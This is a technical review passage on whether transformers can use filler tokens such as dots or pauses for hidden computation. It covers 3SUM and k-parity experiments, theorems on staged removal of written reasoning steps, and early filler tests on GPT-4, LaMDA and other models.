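The successful training mixes dots with written pair sums. To find out whether the pair sums matter, Pfau and colleagues trained the same 34-million-weight model without them, either on sequences of dots alone or on dots mixed with instance-adaptive steps, which depend on the results of earlier steps. Neither kind of training taught the model to use the dots.

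| Training data | Tuples per list | Accuracy with dots |
|---|---|---|
| Dots and pair sums | 12 | 100% |
| Dots alone | 14 | about 71% in all three runs |
| Dots and instance-adaptive steps | 10, 12 and 14 | no better than an immediate answer in eight of nine runs |

### Dots alone

Three dots-only models, trained from different random starting weights on lists of fourteen three-digit tuples, all ended at about 71%. If Pfau and colleagues used their usual five epochs over 10 million problems, each model trained on 50 million rows of dots, twice as many as the mixed model. In that case, too little training on dots would not explain the failure.

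Pfau and colleagues describe 71% as the same accuracy a model reaches when it answers immediately. The only immediate-answer accuracy they give as a number is 66%, for lists of twelve, so the comparison is rough. The share of "True" lists probably changes with length, so the five-point difference is not evidence that the dots helped. Three runs ending at the same level would be consistent with models learning only which answer is more common, but the figures do not rule out a little real calculation.

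The failure of training on dots alone is still a problem of learnability rather than expressivity. A model of the same design, trained on the mixture, used its dots to solve at least 98% of fourteen-tuple lists, so suitable weights exist.

### Dots mixed with instance-adaptive steps

In the other runs, the written half of the data followed the column-by-column method. Pfau and colleagues trained these models for ten epochs, a number they call arbitrary, on lists of ten, twelve and fourteen tuples, then tested the models on rows of dots. At twelve and fourteen tuples, no run was more accurate than an immediate answer.

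One run at ten tuples scored above 95%. To test whether this model relied on its dots, Pfau and colleagues gave it only a tenth of them, and it still reached 93.0%. Ten tuples form 45 pairs, so at two dots per pair, a tenth is about nine dots. Each pair belongs to eight of the 120 triples, so nine dots storing one pair's sum each could cover at most 72 triples. The model probably did most of its computation at the answer position, so it hardly counts as a case of learning to use filler.

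This model nearly solved lists of ten three-digit tuples with hardly any dots, although dots gave a clear advantage on such lists in the experiments with wider tuples. Some of the immediate-answer baseline's trouble at this length must therefore come from training rather than from a lack of room for the calculation. The instance-adaptive steps may even have helped the model find a compact solution, since Pfau and colleagues found that such written steps improved immediate answers on lists of eight.

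It is less clear which property of the instance-adaptive steps kept them from helping the model use dots. Their dependence on earlier results is shallow. With three digits per tuple, at most three column sums follow one another, and a model could compute all three at once without waiting to see whether the first is zero. But the steps also lack fixed places in the text, so the model cannot learn a fixed task for each position and carry it over to the dot there. Pfau and colleagues do not report training on pair sums in a random order, which would help tell the two explanations apart because each sum would still depend only on the input but would no longer have a fixed place. If that training also failed, the lack of fixed places would be enough to explain the result.

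### Two obstacles to learning

Pfau and colleagues attribute the failures to two obstacles. One is the lack of dense supervision. The data doesn't label what a dot should hold, so the final answer provides the only guidance. Baherwani, Goldstein and Panda (2026), in *Not All LLM Reasoning is Visible in the Chain-of-Thought*, point out that the error on an answer flows back through the hidden vectors at the filler positions and adjusts the weights that produced them. They are describing Qwen3-235B, a far larger model that they trained with rewards for correct answers, but the same is true of the 3SUM models.

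On 3SUM, however, this signal is weak for any single dot. In a list of fourteen, each pair belongs to 12 of the 364 triples. Suppose a dots-only model happens to store one correct pair sum at one dot and compares it with the remaining tuples. If the list has a single matching triple, the comparison reveals the match only about 3% of the time. One correct dot therefore helps the model little, and it needs dozens, each with a different pair, to answer reliably. Later proofs about learning without intermediate steps formalize this kind of difficulty for other problems.

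*Rethinking Thinking Tokens* (2024) proposes a different cause. All copies of a filler token start from the same embedding, the learned vector that represents the token at the model's input. If the copies serve different purposes in different places, training pushes this vector in inconsistent directions. In one example from the paper, the embedding hardly moved from its starting value. This may slow learning, but it cannot by itself explain failure on 3SUM, because the model trained with the successful recipe learned to calculate over dots that also shared one embedding.

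The other obstacle, according to Pfau and colleagues, is that a chain of thought usually teaches instance-adaptive procedures, in which later steps depend on the results of earlier ones, and a model cannot spread these over a row of dots. A model trained on such text would have to learn a parallel method without seeing examples of it. In the 3SUM runs, a parallel method existed and the model had the capacity to carry it out, but did not learn it in training.

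### Needed here, or needed in general?

Pfau and colleagues conclude that learning to use filler "requires specific, dense supervision to converge". Their runs support the narrower claim that the two alternatives they tried were not enough for this model, this task and this amount of training. A handful of failed runs cannot rule out every other way of training, so they don't show that parallelizable written steps are necessary in general.

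Both sets of runs test only 3SUM, not 2SUM-Transform, and all the models have four layers. The dots-only result comes from three runs, all at the longest list length in the main experiments. Pfau and colleagues do not report trying to start with short lists and gradually lengthen them. They used standard settings for the runs with dots and did not tune those settings. They also acknowledge that one of their immediate-answer models probably needed more than its 25 epochs, so five or ten epochs may have been too few for harder kinds of learning.

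The runs also don't show how much supervision the model needs. The successful mixture labels every pair sum in half of the sequences, but labeling one sequence in a hundred, or only a few of the pairs, might be enough. The successful supervision is also both dense and parallelizable. The instance-adaptive runs show that dense labels are not enough when steps depend on earlier steps, but no run tests sparse labels for parallelizable steps.

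London and Kanade extend the result to parity, with a different way of supplying labels. They put the targets directly on the filler positions instead of mixing two kinds of sequences, and the model learned only with these targets. Citing their own results and those on 3SUM, they write that filler improves performance only with explicit, parallelizable supervision. They also say that their theory does not address what models can learn. However, parity and 3SUM are both demanding tests, because each has a yes-or-no answer that can flip when a single part of the input changes, and a partial solution earns little reward. Tasks that reward partial progress might need less supervision.

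Experiments with real language tasks suggest that this is so. In *Think before you speak*, Goyal, Ji and colleagues (2023) trained a model with a billion weights on 200 billion tokens of web text. They inserted a special pause token at random places, amounting to 10% of each sequence, and did not train the model to predict the pauses. They then finetuned the model (trained it further on a particular task) with 10 or 50 pauses between question and answer. The training included no written steps showing what to compute at a pause.

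On eight of nine tasks, this model outperformed one trained without pauses. The largest gain was 18 points on SQuAD, where the model extracts answers from a passage. On GSM8k, a set of school math problems, accuracy rose only from 7.5% to 8.5%. The two models were trained separately, so better weights could account for some of the difference. To check this, Goyal and colleagues finetuned and tested the model pretrained with pauses without using any pauses. It improved clearly on only two tasks, so on most tasks the gains seem to come from having pauses before the answer.

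This is evidence that models don't generally need parallelizable written steps, but they may still need plentiful training signals. In the web text, every ordinary word after a pause provides a signal that can train the model to compute something useful during the pause. In the dots-only runs on 3SUM, a whole row of dots leads to a single "True" or "False". When Goyal and colleagues added pauses only at finetuning, they found smaller gains on about five tasks and worse performance on GSM8k. The amount and timing of training with filler therefore seem to matter even when the filler positions have no labels.

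A study of GPT-2, a small OpenAI model from 2019, also shows that the way of mixing written steps and filler matters. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (2024) includes several comparisons on GSM8k:

| Training on GSM8k | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Answers only, no pauses | 16.5% |
| Answers only, with pauses | 16.4% |
| Written steps removed in stages, no pauses | 21.6% |
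| Written steps replaced by pauses in stages | 24.1% |

Pauses added nothing when the model trained on answers alone, as on 3SUM. But when the researchers replaced the written steps with pauses in stages, the model did 7.6 points better than with plain answers. The staged training alone gave 5.1 of those points, and the pauses added the other 2.5. Solutions to word problems usually contain steps that build on earlier ones, so some transfer to filler seems possible even from steps that can't be done in parallel. Pfau and colleagues trained their models on both written steps and dots from the start, and the models may have failed as much because of that schedule as because of the steps.

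Three runs are a small sample because results can vary widely between runs. In the same study, models trained on answers with pauses averaged 77.7% on ProntoQA, a test of logical deduction, with a spread of 21 points between runs. The three dots-only runs on 3SUM agreed much more closely, but success could still be rare enough that none of the three would show it.

Together, these results make it plausible that small models need written pair sums, or something like them, to learn exactly which part of a computation to do at each of many identical dots. The results do not support the same requirement for every benefit from filler. Still, training a large model directly on filler has proved difficult. Baherwani and colleagues finetuned Qwen3-235B on examples with filler and found no transfer in any configuration they tried.

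### Two conditions for language models

In 2024, Pfau and colleagues turned their findings into a prediction about large language models. They expected such models to start using filler if two conditions held:

1. Ordinary text contains enough problems that a fixed-depth model can solve by dividing the work among token positions.
2. Ordinary text contains enough parallelizable demonstrations of how to solve them, rather than only reasoning in which each step waits for the last.

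Some text clearly meets the second condition. For example, a reader can work out each entry in a table of squares or a worksheet's answer key without the others. The open questions were whether enough of this text exists and whether a model that learns from it can apply the same skill to filler. London and Kanade were doubtful in 2025, because training data for reasoning tends to consist of sequential steps.

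The prediction is that language models will gain from filler if both conditions hold. If they had continued to gain nothing, at least one condition would have been in doubt. But a gain does not prove that both hold, because models might learn to use filler in some other way.

Many language models now gain from filler without any training aimed at it, and *Reading Between the Dots* describes such results as overturning the earlier view for the largest models. The results do overturn the claim that models need supervision designed for the task, but the failures of the small 3SUM models are still valid findings about those models. In *Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time*, Jang, Yang and Augenstein (2025) also tested versions of a model saved during training and found that it gradually got better at using filler. This suggests that ordinary training can teach the skill, but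 it does not show which part of the training text teaches it.

Models might learn to compute over filler tokens from parallelizable demonstrations, or from a habit of working ahead. *Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (2024) tests whether a model computes things at one position that it will need only later. A model learned to do this on an artificial task that required it. GPT-2 did little of this on natural text, but larger models did more. For instance, a model reading a list of capitals could look up each country as it goes, because a later sentence may mention it. The training signal would come from predicting that later sentence, so the lookup would not need a written step to label it.

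If large models learned to use filler in this way, the second condition is too narrow, because text can train useful work at earlier positions without demonstrating a parallel method. One test would be to pretrain two models on the same text, but with tables, answer keys and similar lists removed for one of them, and compare how much each gains from filler. If the model trained without the lists still showed the gain, parallelizable demonstrations would not be its source.

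## Why the final answer alone is a weak training signal, and how removing steps in stages helps

On 3SUM, models trained only on dots and final answers never learned to use the dots, but a few failed runs are not enough to explain why. For a simpler problem, k-parity, researchers have proved that training on the final answer gives a model almost no information about how to solve the problem, and that training on every step makes it easy. Later work shows that the model can then stop writing the steps if they are removed gradually during training.

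### What the final answer reveals about k-parity

In k-parity, the input is a list of n bits, each +1 or −1. The answer is the product of the bits at k secret positions, which stay the same in every example. If the secret positions are 2, 5 and 6, the input (+1, −1, +1, +1, −1, −1) has the answer (−1) × (−1) × (−1) = −1. The model is trained on many inputs with their answers and has to predict the answers for new inputs.

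On k-parity, a model does no better than chance until it has found all k secret positions. If the secret positions are 2, 5 and 6 and the model has found only 2 and 5, it can multiply those two bits, but the bit at position 6 flips the result half the time. On 3SUM, by contrast, one correct pair sum at one dot improves the answers slightly.

This makes the gradient nearly useless. The gradient measures how a small change in each weight would change the error, and it can only guide the model if it differs from one secret to another. But any two different sets of positions give products that agree on exactly half of all inputs, so the products are uncorrelated. Changing a weight slightly changes the model's outputs in some pattern across the inputs, and the gradient depends on the secret only as far as this pattern correlates with the true product. No pattern can correlate strongly with many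 uncorrelated products at once. On average over all secrets, the variance of the gradient is therefore at most about

F² / (number of possible secrets),

where F measures how strongly the model's output responds to its weights. With 32 secret positions among 64, there are about 1.8 × 10¹⁸ possible secrets. The part of the gradient that depends on the secret is then typically about a billionth of F, while ordinary 32-bit arithmetic keeps only about seven digits.

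Kim and Suzuki (2024), in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought*, turn this argument into a theorem about training on a finite set of examples. Its conditions are:

- The inputs and the secret are random, and k grows in proportion to n.
- The model can be any differentiable function whose gradients grow at most polynomially with n.
- Training sees only the gradient averaged over all examples, with a small error that an adversary may choose.

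With exponentially many examples and exponentially small errors, no training procedure that uses a polynomial number of gradients does noticeably better than always predicting 0. The result is much weaker for polynomially many examples, because different products correlate by chance in a smaller dataset, so the gradient may reveal some information about the secret. For a model like Kim and Suzuki's and about n¹² examples, the theorem rules out success only within roughly n^¼ updates.

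The examples contain enough information to find the secret. Gaussian elimination, which treats each example as an equation and combines the equations, needs only about n examples and n³ steps. The theorem excludes such methods because the model processes each example separately and learns only from the averaged gradient. A transformer can still represent the solution. *Transformers Learn Shortcuts to Automata* (Liu, Ash and colleagues, 2022) shows that a single transformer layer can compute parity by using attention to count the relevant bits and the feed-forward part to work out whether the count is odd or even. Those weights are hard to find through training because the averaged gradient gives little information about them.

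### Labels on every step

The difficulty disappears when training also labels intermediate products. Suppose k = 8. Multiplying the eight secret bits in pairs gives four products, multiplying those in pairs gives two more, and multiplying those two gives the answer. The calculation is a tree of seven products, including the answer.

Kim and Suzuki gave each product its own position after the input and trained a one-layer transformer to predict all of them. They used teacher forcing, so during training the model received the correct earlier products even if its own predictions were wrong. Each label is now the product of only two earlier values, and the product of any other two matches it only by chance. With 64 input bits, the model has to pick one pair out of a few thousand instead of one set out of 10¹⁸. Kim and Suzuki prove that slightly more than n² examples and a single gradient update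 are enough, whatever the secret positions are.

The experiments used 100,000 examples of 64 bits, with 8, 16 or 32 secret positions. With 32, the model trained on the final answer alone stopped improving almost immediately, and its error stayed as high as if it always predicted 0. The model had enough room and depth for the calculation, because it had 31 positions after the input and could run repeatedly over its own output. Using several layers instead of repeated passes did not help either.

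Labels alone were not enough either. A model that had to build on its own predictions learned some of the lower products but never the answer, because one wrong product makes every product above it in the tree meaningless. Training succeeded with teacher forcing, or with a filter that blanked the higher levels until the model had learned the lower ones. The model has to learn the products from the bottom up, or receive correct lower products while it learns the higher ones.

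### Taking the written steps away

A model trained this way still has to write out the products before it can answer. *Internalization* is training that gradually removes or blanks written steps until the model does them in its hidden states. *Implicit Chain of Thought Reasoning via Knowledge Distillation* (2023) trained a second model to predict the hidden states of a teacher model that writes its steps. *From Explicit CoT to Implicit CoT* (Deng, Choi and Shieber, 2024) introduced a simpler method that needs no teacher. It first trains a model to write all the steps, then repeatedly deletes the first few remaining tokens of the steps from the training data and continues training, until only the question and answer remain.

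For 12 × 34, the steps are the partial products 48 and 360, and the answer is 408. The model first learns to write both partial products. Then the digits of 48 disappear from the training text one by one, followed by those of 360. At each stage, the model only has to do a little more of a calculation it already knows without writing it out.

| Task and model | Immediate answer | After staged removal | Written steps |
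|---|---|---|---|
| Four-digit multiplication, GPT-2 Small | 29% | 100% | 100% |
| Nine-digit multiplication, GPT-2 Small | 0% | 99% | 100% |
| GSM8K, GPT-2 Small | 13% | 30% | 41% |
| GSM8K, Phi-3 3.8B | 28% | 31% | 74% |
| GSM8K, Mistral 7B | 38% | 51% | 68% |

The models in the first column were trained on answers without steps. The written steps for nine-digit multiplication take 246 tokens, but GPT-2 Small has only 12 layers, so the trained model cannot use one layer per token and must do much of the work in parallel. On the GSM8K word problems, staged removal recovered less of the benefit of written steps, and with Phi-3 it recovered very little.

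The method is also fragile. Deng and colleagues removed eight tokens per pass through the data, and when they removed sixteen on seven-digit multiplication, training failed. They had to reset the optimizer's running statistics whenever they removed tokens. In about 2% of cases they also removed extra tokens ahead of schedule to make the change to the next stage less sudden. Even then, one of two nine-digit runs that differed only in their random seed failed, so the method does not reliably reach 99%.

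Removing tokens from the end of the steps instead of the beginning worked much worse. Deng and colleagues suspect that this leaves the model too few positions for the remaining work. It can spread the work of the early steps over the whole input, but the last steps depend on earlier ones, and few positions lie between the remaining steps and the answer. If so, putting filler where the deleted steps had been should help. In the GPT-2 experiments on GSM8K described earlier, replacing steps with pauses gave 2.5 points more than deleting them when both were done in stages, which is consistent with this explanation.

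### A theorem about blank positions

In *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, Huang, Zhu and colleagues prove that staged removal can teach a transformer to solve k-parity over filler. They keep the tree of products but replace its levels one after another with blank padding, so the sequence stays the same length and the blank positions remain available for computation. Training works as follows:

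1. Set all attention weights to zero.
2. At stage t, draw a new batch of problems with every product written in its place, then replace the lowest t − 1 levels of the tree with zeros.
3. Predict the products that are still written from the output of layer t, and make one gradient update to reduce the squared error.
4. Round every weight to the nearest whole number.
5. Move to the next stage, and stop after log₂ k stages.

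For k = 8, this takes three stages:

| Stage | Blank products | Written products | What the new layer learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 7 | The four products of secret bits |
| 2 | 4 | 3 | The two products above them |
| 3 | 6 | 1 | The answer |

At the second stage, the four lowest products no longer appear in the text, but the first layer has already learned to compute them and stores them at the blank positions. The second layer can therefore search for the right pairs among these stored values as it would among written ones. Each stage requires only a search over pairs, so the model never has to find all eight secret positions at once. Removing the products one at a time would take seven stages instead of three, or 1,023 instead of 10 for k = 1,024.

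The theorem concerns a transformer with log₂ k layers, where k is a power of two and grows in proportion to n. If each stage uses slightly more than n² examples and computes the gradient accurately enough, the trained model almost certainly solves k-parity from the input bits and blanks alone when n is large. Its error shrinks faster than any inverse power of n. The total number of examples is therefore polynomial in n, and training takes log₂ k updates.

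Huang and colleagues contrast this with training on answers alone, which they describe as hopeless with any polynomial number of examples and updates. Kim and Suzuki's theorem is weaker than that, because the number of updates it rules out depends on the number of examples. Even so, the staged method is much faster than anything yet guaranteed for ordinary training on answers.

The proof also relies on a much simplified transformer, in which only the attention weights change during training:

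- Fixed gates determine which layer writes at which position. For k = 8, the first layer writes only at the positions of the four lowest products, the second at the next two and the third at the last. With ordinary residual connections, untrained layers would write at all positions and add noise about n times stronger than the signal.
- A special attention mask lets the position of each product read only the input and lower levels of the tree.
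- Rounding the weights removes small errors and keeps finished layers from changing at later stages.
- A fixed function replaces the feed-forward part and turns the average of two bits into their product. Equal bits average to +1 or −1, which the function maps to +1. Unequal bits average to 0, which it maps to −1.
- Attention depends only on position and ignores what the tokens contain.

The gates and the mask fix in advance which layer does which part of the work at which position, which is much of what a model has to discover on 3SUM. With them, the model still has to find the right pair of values for each product. Attention by position suits k-parity, where the same positions matter in every problem. On 3SUM, it would be enough to fetch pairs of tuples but not to find the third, which the model has to match by its digits.

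Huang and colleagues tested the method on 30 bits with 16 secret positions, which gives about 145 million possible secrets. They used a four-layer version of the same simplified transformer and trained it for 500 updates at each of four stages, rather than the single update in the theorem. The error jumped each time they blanked out another level of steps, then quickly fell back to nearly zero. Once all the written steps were blank, the model answered all 2,000 new problems correctly. Its attention maps showed each layer attending to the right two values for each product. This confirms the mechanism in the proof, but because the gates and the mask were fixed here too, it does not show that an ordinary transformer would learn to divide the computation among its layers in the same way.

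The theorem shows that a model can learn to compute at blank positions, but not that k-parity requires them. In *Learning through Internalization*, Tsilivis, Joshi and colleagues (2026) prove a similar result for a one-layer model without filler. Their written steps give the parity of the first secret bit, then of the first two, then of the first three, and so on. Training deletes one step per stage, starting with the first, so the model has to find only one more secret bit each time. The final model gives the correct answer for every possible input. One layer is enough because a fixed function in the model already turns a sum into its parity. Together, the two theorems suggest that gradual removal is what makes k-parity learnable, and that blanks are one place where a model can store intermediate results.

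### Serial steps with parallel shortcuts

Running results look serial because each builds on the one before. Tsilivis and colleagues also studied such steps in experiments with *semiautomata*, simple machines that update their state with each input symbol. One example is a counter modulo 7, which keeps a running total and starts again from 0 when it reaches 7. Given the inputs 3, 6 and 5, it moves from 0 to 3, then 2, then 0. They also tested S₃, which tracks the order of three objects as they are rearranged.

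The model receives 15, 20 or 25 input symbols and has to predict the final state. Tsilivis and colleagues compared three kinds of training on four-layer transformers, with 30 runs for each setting, and counted a run as successful if it reached more than 95% accuracy:

- Models trained only on the final state failed.
- Models trained to write every intermediate state succeeded.
- Models that first wrote every state and then lost them in stages, starting with the earliest, often succeeded without writing any intermediate state.

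In one comparison on counters modulo 3, 5 and 7, staged removal worked in only about a third of the runs when the states were removed from the beginning, and in none when they were removed from the end. Tsilivis and colleagues explain this pattern differently from Deng and colleagues. Removing states from the beginning keeps the long calculation at the same position, right after the input. Removing them from the end moves the calculation at every stage, so a model that relies on absolute positions has to learn it again.

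A model with far fewer layers than steps can succeed only if a parallel shortcut exists, and these tasks have one. For a counter, attention can add up all the inputs at once, and the feed-forward part can reduce the total modulo 7. For S₃, a model can first track whether the rearrangements so far have reversed the cyclic order of the objects, which is a count modulo 2. It can then use this to decide in which direction each rotation counts, and add the rotations modulo 3. Liu and colleagues prove that transformers with a fixed number of layers can simulate a large class of semiautomata, called solvable, which includes both counters and S₃. For the others, a fixed number of layers is not enough on long inputs unless the complexity classes TC⁰ and NC¹ are equal, which most researchers doubt. The smallest of these has sixty states, one for each even permutation of five objects.

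The trained models seem to rely on such shortcuts. Some runs succeeded with a single layer. Tsilivis and colleagues also compared models with similar numbers of weights on a counter modulo 7. Wide models with 4 layers did better than narrow ones with 25, although only the narrow ones had a layer for each of the 25 steps. The experiments therefore show that written steps can teach a model a calculation even if it later has to carry it out by another, parallel method, but they don't show that a model can internalize truly serial reasoning.

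Models internalized counters modulo a prime number, such as 11 or 13, less often than counters modulo 14, 15 or 16. Tsilivis and colleagues conjecture that the model splits a count modulo 14 into counts modulo 2 and modulo 7, which it can compute in parallel with a smaller network. This would explain the results for 14 and 15 but not for 16, which is a power of a single prime and cannot be split this way.

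Shortcuts also tend to fail on unusual inputs. When the test sequences contained more large numbers than the training data, models that wrote out their states still did well, but internalized models succeeded much less often. In some runs, accuracy on these inputs fell further each time training removed another state. A model that writes its states only adds two small numbers at a time, whereas a model that uses the shortcut has to reduce much larger totals, up to 150 for a counter modulo 7 with 25 inputs. If a total rarely occurs in training, the model may not have learned its remainder. Liu and colleagues found the same weakness in transformers that compute parity without written steps.

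### Is it the order of the stages?

These results differ from the 3SUM result, where instance-adaptive steps did not teach the model to use dots. Here, written steps that depend on one another did lead to a parallel calculation. The staged schedule may explain the difference.

Another experiment by Tsilivis and colleagues suggests that the order of the stages is not essential. They trained transformers on counters with a random mixture of all the stages, so any batch could contain the full chain of states, only the final state, or anything in between. A token before the answer specified how many tokens to write. The resulting models could also answer immediately, or write all the states when the token specified the full length. A simpler neural network gave a similar result on k-parity with 25 bits, 12 secret positions and errors in 10% of the answers. It received the running results as extra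 inputs, some or all of which were replaced with random bits during training. The network failed to learn without any running results, but succeeded with either the staged schedule or the random mixture.

The important difference from 3SUM may therefore be the intermediate examples, which have just a few steps missing. Pfau and colleagues' training data contained none, so a model could not take over the calculation gradually, but it did not need to because the steps were parallelizable.

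Another difference is that a counter's written states always appear in the same order, while the instance-adaptive steps on 3SUM have no fixed places. Removing only some steps might not help if the model cannot tell which calculation is missing. Training on 3SUM with some of the instance-adaptive steps replaced by dots would help separate these explanations.

How many positions have labels may matter even when the model never reads written steps. Liu and colleagues trained transformers to output a semiautomaton's state after every input symbol in a single pass, without feeding any state back. With enough layers, the best of 20 runs exceeded 99% accuracy on sequences of 100 symbols for every finite-state semiautomaton they tried, including those that are not solvable. When they hid more of the labels during training on permutations of five objects, the transformers could fail to find a good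 solution. Labels at every position gave enough guidance to learn a parallel method directly, much as the targets on filler positions did in London and Kanade's parity experiments.

The success of the random mixture matters for language models because nobody arranges their training text into stages of gradually shorter reasoning, but the text does contain both long and short explanations of similar problems. Tsilivis and colleagues suggest that this variety could help models learn tasks they could not learn from answers alone. If so, a model might learn from ordinary text to do some steps internally instead of writing them out, although the mixture experiments do not show that it would use filler tokens to do so.

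## Early tests of language models not trained on filler

To test whether ordinary training teaches a model to use filler, researchers can give filler to an *off-the-shelf model*, a pretrained language model used as released, with no training aimed at filler tokens. Tests of this kind in 2022 and 2023 showed almost no gain, and Pfau and colleagues built 3SUM to find out why. Many current models do gain measurably, by up to 13 points in tests by Baherwani and colleagues.

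### Dots in place of written reasoning

Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*, showed that large models solve more word problems when the prompt contains a few examples with written steps. The steps might help only because they give the model more tokens to compute over. To test this, Wei and colleagues prompted models to write a row of dots before the answer, with as many dots as there are characters in the equation that solves the problem. LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion weights, gave these results on four sets of math word problems:

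| Problems | Immediate answer | Dots | Written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 6.5% | 6.4% | 14.3% |
| SVAMP | 29.5% | 28.0% | 36.7% |
| ASDiv | 40.1% | 39.4% | 46.6% |
| MAWPS | 43.2% | 41.3% | 57.9% |

Dots did not help on any of the four. PaLM, a Google model with 540 billion weights, also did about as well on GSM8K with dots as without them. Wei and colleagues concluded that extra computation alone does not explain why written steps help. However, their rows of dots were short. The equation 5 + 6 = 11 has ten characters, including spaces, so the model gets only ten dots for it.

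In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested longer rows of dots. They wanted to know whether a chain of thought accurately represents how a model reaches its answer. If a model did as well with dots as with words, it could be computing the answer in its hidden vectors, and the words might not reflect that computation.

The experiment used a chat model with 175 billion weights and eight multiple-choice tests on which written reasoning was expected to help. The model first wrote 100 chains of thought for each question. The chain of thought was then replaced with filler tokens, each consisting of a space and three periods. The number of filler tokens rose in steps of five, from zero to the length of the longest chain.

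Accuracy did not rise on any test, however long the filler. On TruthfulQA and OpenBookQA it fell slightly with long filler, perhaps because the model had rarely seen such text in training. Lanham and colleagues took the lack of improvement as evidence that models do not use extra tokens for helpful unstated reasoning.

The model's scores with and without written steps show how much a filler test could have found:

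| Test | Subject | Without written steps | With written steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | Algebra word problems | 28% | 43% |
| LogiQA | Logical reasoning | 42% | 43% |
| MMLU | Exam questions in 57 subjects | 68% | 71% |
| HellaSwag | Completing a text | 71% | 66% |
| TruthfulQA | Common misconceptions | 59% | 63% |
| OpenBookQA | Elementary science | 82% | 84% |
| ARC (Challenge) | Harder school science | 88% | 90% |
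| ARC (Easy) | Easier school science | 96% | 96% |

AQuA was the only test on which written steps added more than five points. If filler had helped half as much as written steps, the gain on most of the other tests would have been two points or less. A flat curve on those tests is therefore only weak evidence that filler doesn't help, and most of the evidence comes from AQuA.

The comparison also lacked a condition in which the model answered immediately after the question. Even with zero dots, more than twenty tokens of fixed text came between the question and the model's choice, including "Let's think step by step" and a request for the most likely answer. This text is the same for every question, so it is filler too. A model that could use filler might already have benefited from it, which would have made the dots look less useful.

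Researchers still use this replacement to test faithfulness, but usually to learn whether the answer depends on the written text rather than whether dots improve accuracy. For example, *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability* (2025) counts a chain of thought as unfaithful on this measure if the model gives the same answer when three dots replace it. The paper uses a single set of three dots because earlier work had found that non-repeating filler gives more reliable measurements.

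### Counting before the answer

Lanham's negative results prompted Sachan (2023), in *LLMs are (mostly) not helped by filler tokens*, to test other models at Redwood Research, an AI safety organization. Sachan considered four kinds of filler:

- counting to n
- reciting the first n letters of the alphabet
- repeating three dots n times
- opening with a stock phrase, such as "Certainly, I can assist you with that"

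The dots and the stock phrases did poorly in initial trials, so Sachan dropped them. The models wrote the filler themselves. In a typical prompt, Sachan asked for the greatest common divisor of two numbers, told the model to count to 10 before answering, and gave three solved examples in that format.

Sachan ran GPT-4 on four mathematics tasks, and GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 on some of them. GPT-4's results were:

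| Task | Effect of filler on GPT-4 |
|---|---|
| GSM8K word problems | About 10 points better |
| Adding 10 to 15 numbers between −30 and 30 | Noisy, at most a weak gain |
| Greatest common divisor of two numbers | Noisy, no clear trend |
| Next term of a quadratic sequence | No gain |

GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 gained nothing from filler. They also often wrote the filler incorrectly, such as by skipping a number when counting to 20, so their results partly reflect how well they followed the instructions. Baherwani and colleagues, who mostly insert the filler themselves, warn that filler written by the model can produce different selection effects.

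In a second experiment, Sachan tested the GPT-3 family on thirteen tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of problems that often need several steps of reasoning. Sachan measured the probability that each model assigned to the correct answer. This can reveal a smaller effect than accuracy, because a rise from 20% to 30% shows up even if the model still picks a wrong answer. Unlike GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Claude 2, the GPT-3 family provided these probabilities to outside users. It also came in several sizes, so Sachan could look for a trend with size. No model in the family benefited from filler tokens.

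GPT-4's gain on GSM8K is unlikely to be due to chance. Sachan found it highly statistically significant using McNemar's test, which compares the number of problems a model solves only with filler to the number it solves only without it. A second prompt format gave similar results. But the filler prompts also contained an extra instruction, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the added positions from the effect of the changed wording.

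A commenter on the post suggested two other causes. Filler might look so unlike the conversations used in GPT-4's final training that the model reverts to how it behaved after pretraining, when it could have been better at math. Or, if GPT-4 consists of several expert subnetworks, filler might cause it to route the problem to better ones. Sachan doubted both explanations. GPT-3.5 and Claude 2 had gone through similar final training and showed no gain, and it would be surprising if GPT-4 routed ordinary math problems so badly that filler could raise its accuracy by 10 points.

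### Can tokens without information help?

The same commenter argued that filler should never help, because a fixed row of tokens contains no information about the problem and its text cannot record partial results.

Another reader replied that the model can store partial results in the residual stream at the filler positions, even though the text there is fixed. A problem such as 4,382 × 7,519 already contains all the information needed for the answer, but the model needs more computation to work it out.

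The commenter accepted that this was possible in principle, but replied that the effect should then appear in nearly all models or none, and on many benchmarks rather than one. That would follow if a model's use of the positions depended only on its architecture, but it also depends on the weights. On 3SUM, models with the same architecture used the dots or ignored them depending on their training data.

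### What the null results could mean

A test can find no effect for several reasons. The 3SUM experiments of 2024 ruled out one of them, that transformers cannot use filler at all. Earlier work had also suggested that the architecture was not the obstacle. Goyal and colleagues proved in 2023 that, for some tasks with more independent computations than input tokens, a two-layer transformer with enough weights can succeed only with pause tokens. Sachan also mentions that a small transformer Oam Patel trained to find greatest common divisors improved significantly with filler, though Sachan was unsure whether the result would replicate.

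The 2024 experiments did not show whether the large models failed because of their training, their limited ability, the choice of tasks or insensitive tests.

Goyal and colleagues suspected that off-the-shelf models had not learned to use the extra positions. Their billion-weight model trained without pauses did no better when given 10 or 50 periods, unlike the one trained with pauses. They conjecture that standard pretraining biases a model toward quick computation. The 3SUM experiments fit this explanation, since training on dots alone also failed. But those experiments cannot establish what was missing from the training of GPT-3.5 or Claude 2.

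The kind of filler may also matter if models learn to compute over some tokens and not others. Sachan expected phrases like "sure, happy to help" to work better than counting, because they often come between a question and its answer in ordinary text. A few brief trials did not show a strong effect.

Many of the early tests may have used tasks that parallel computation doesn't help with. Sachan later said that choosing BIG-Bench Hard was probably a mistake because its tasks require steps that must be done in order. Many of the science questions used by Lanham and colleagues mainly test knowledge, which filler tokens may do little to supply.

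Finding the greatest common divisor is a better test. The usual method, Euclid's algorithm, is serial, but Sachan describes a parallel one in which each filler position tests a different possible divisor and a later layer picks the largest that works. GPT-4 still showed no clear gain from filler. The task may still be the reason, because testing a divisor may be too hard for a model at one position. Dots helped on 3SUM only when the problems were hard enough, so the task matters, but this does not show which language benchmarks are suitable for testing filler.

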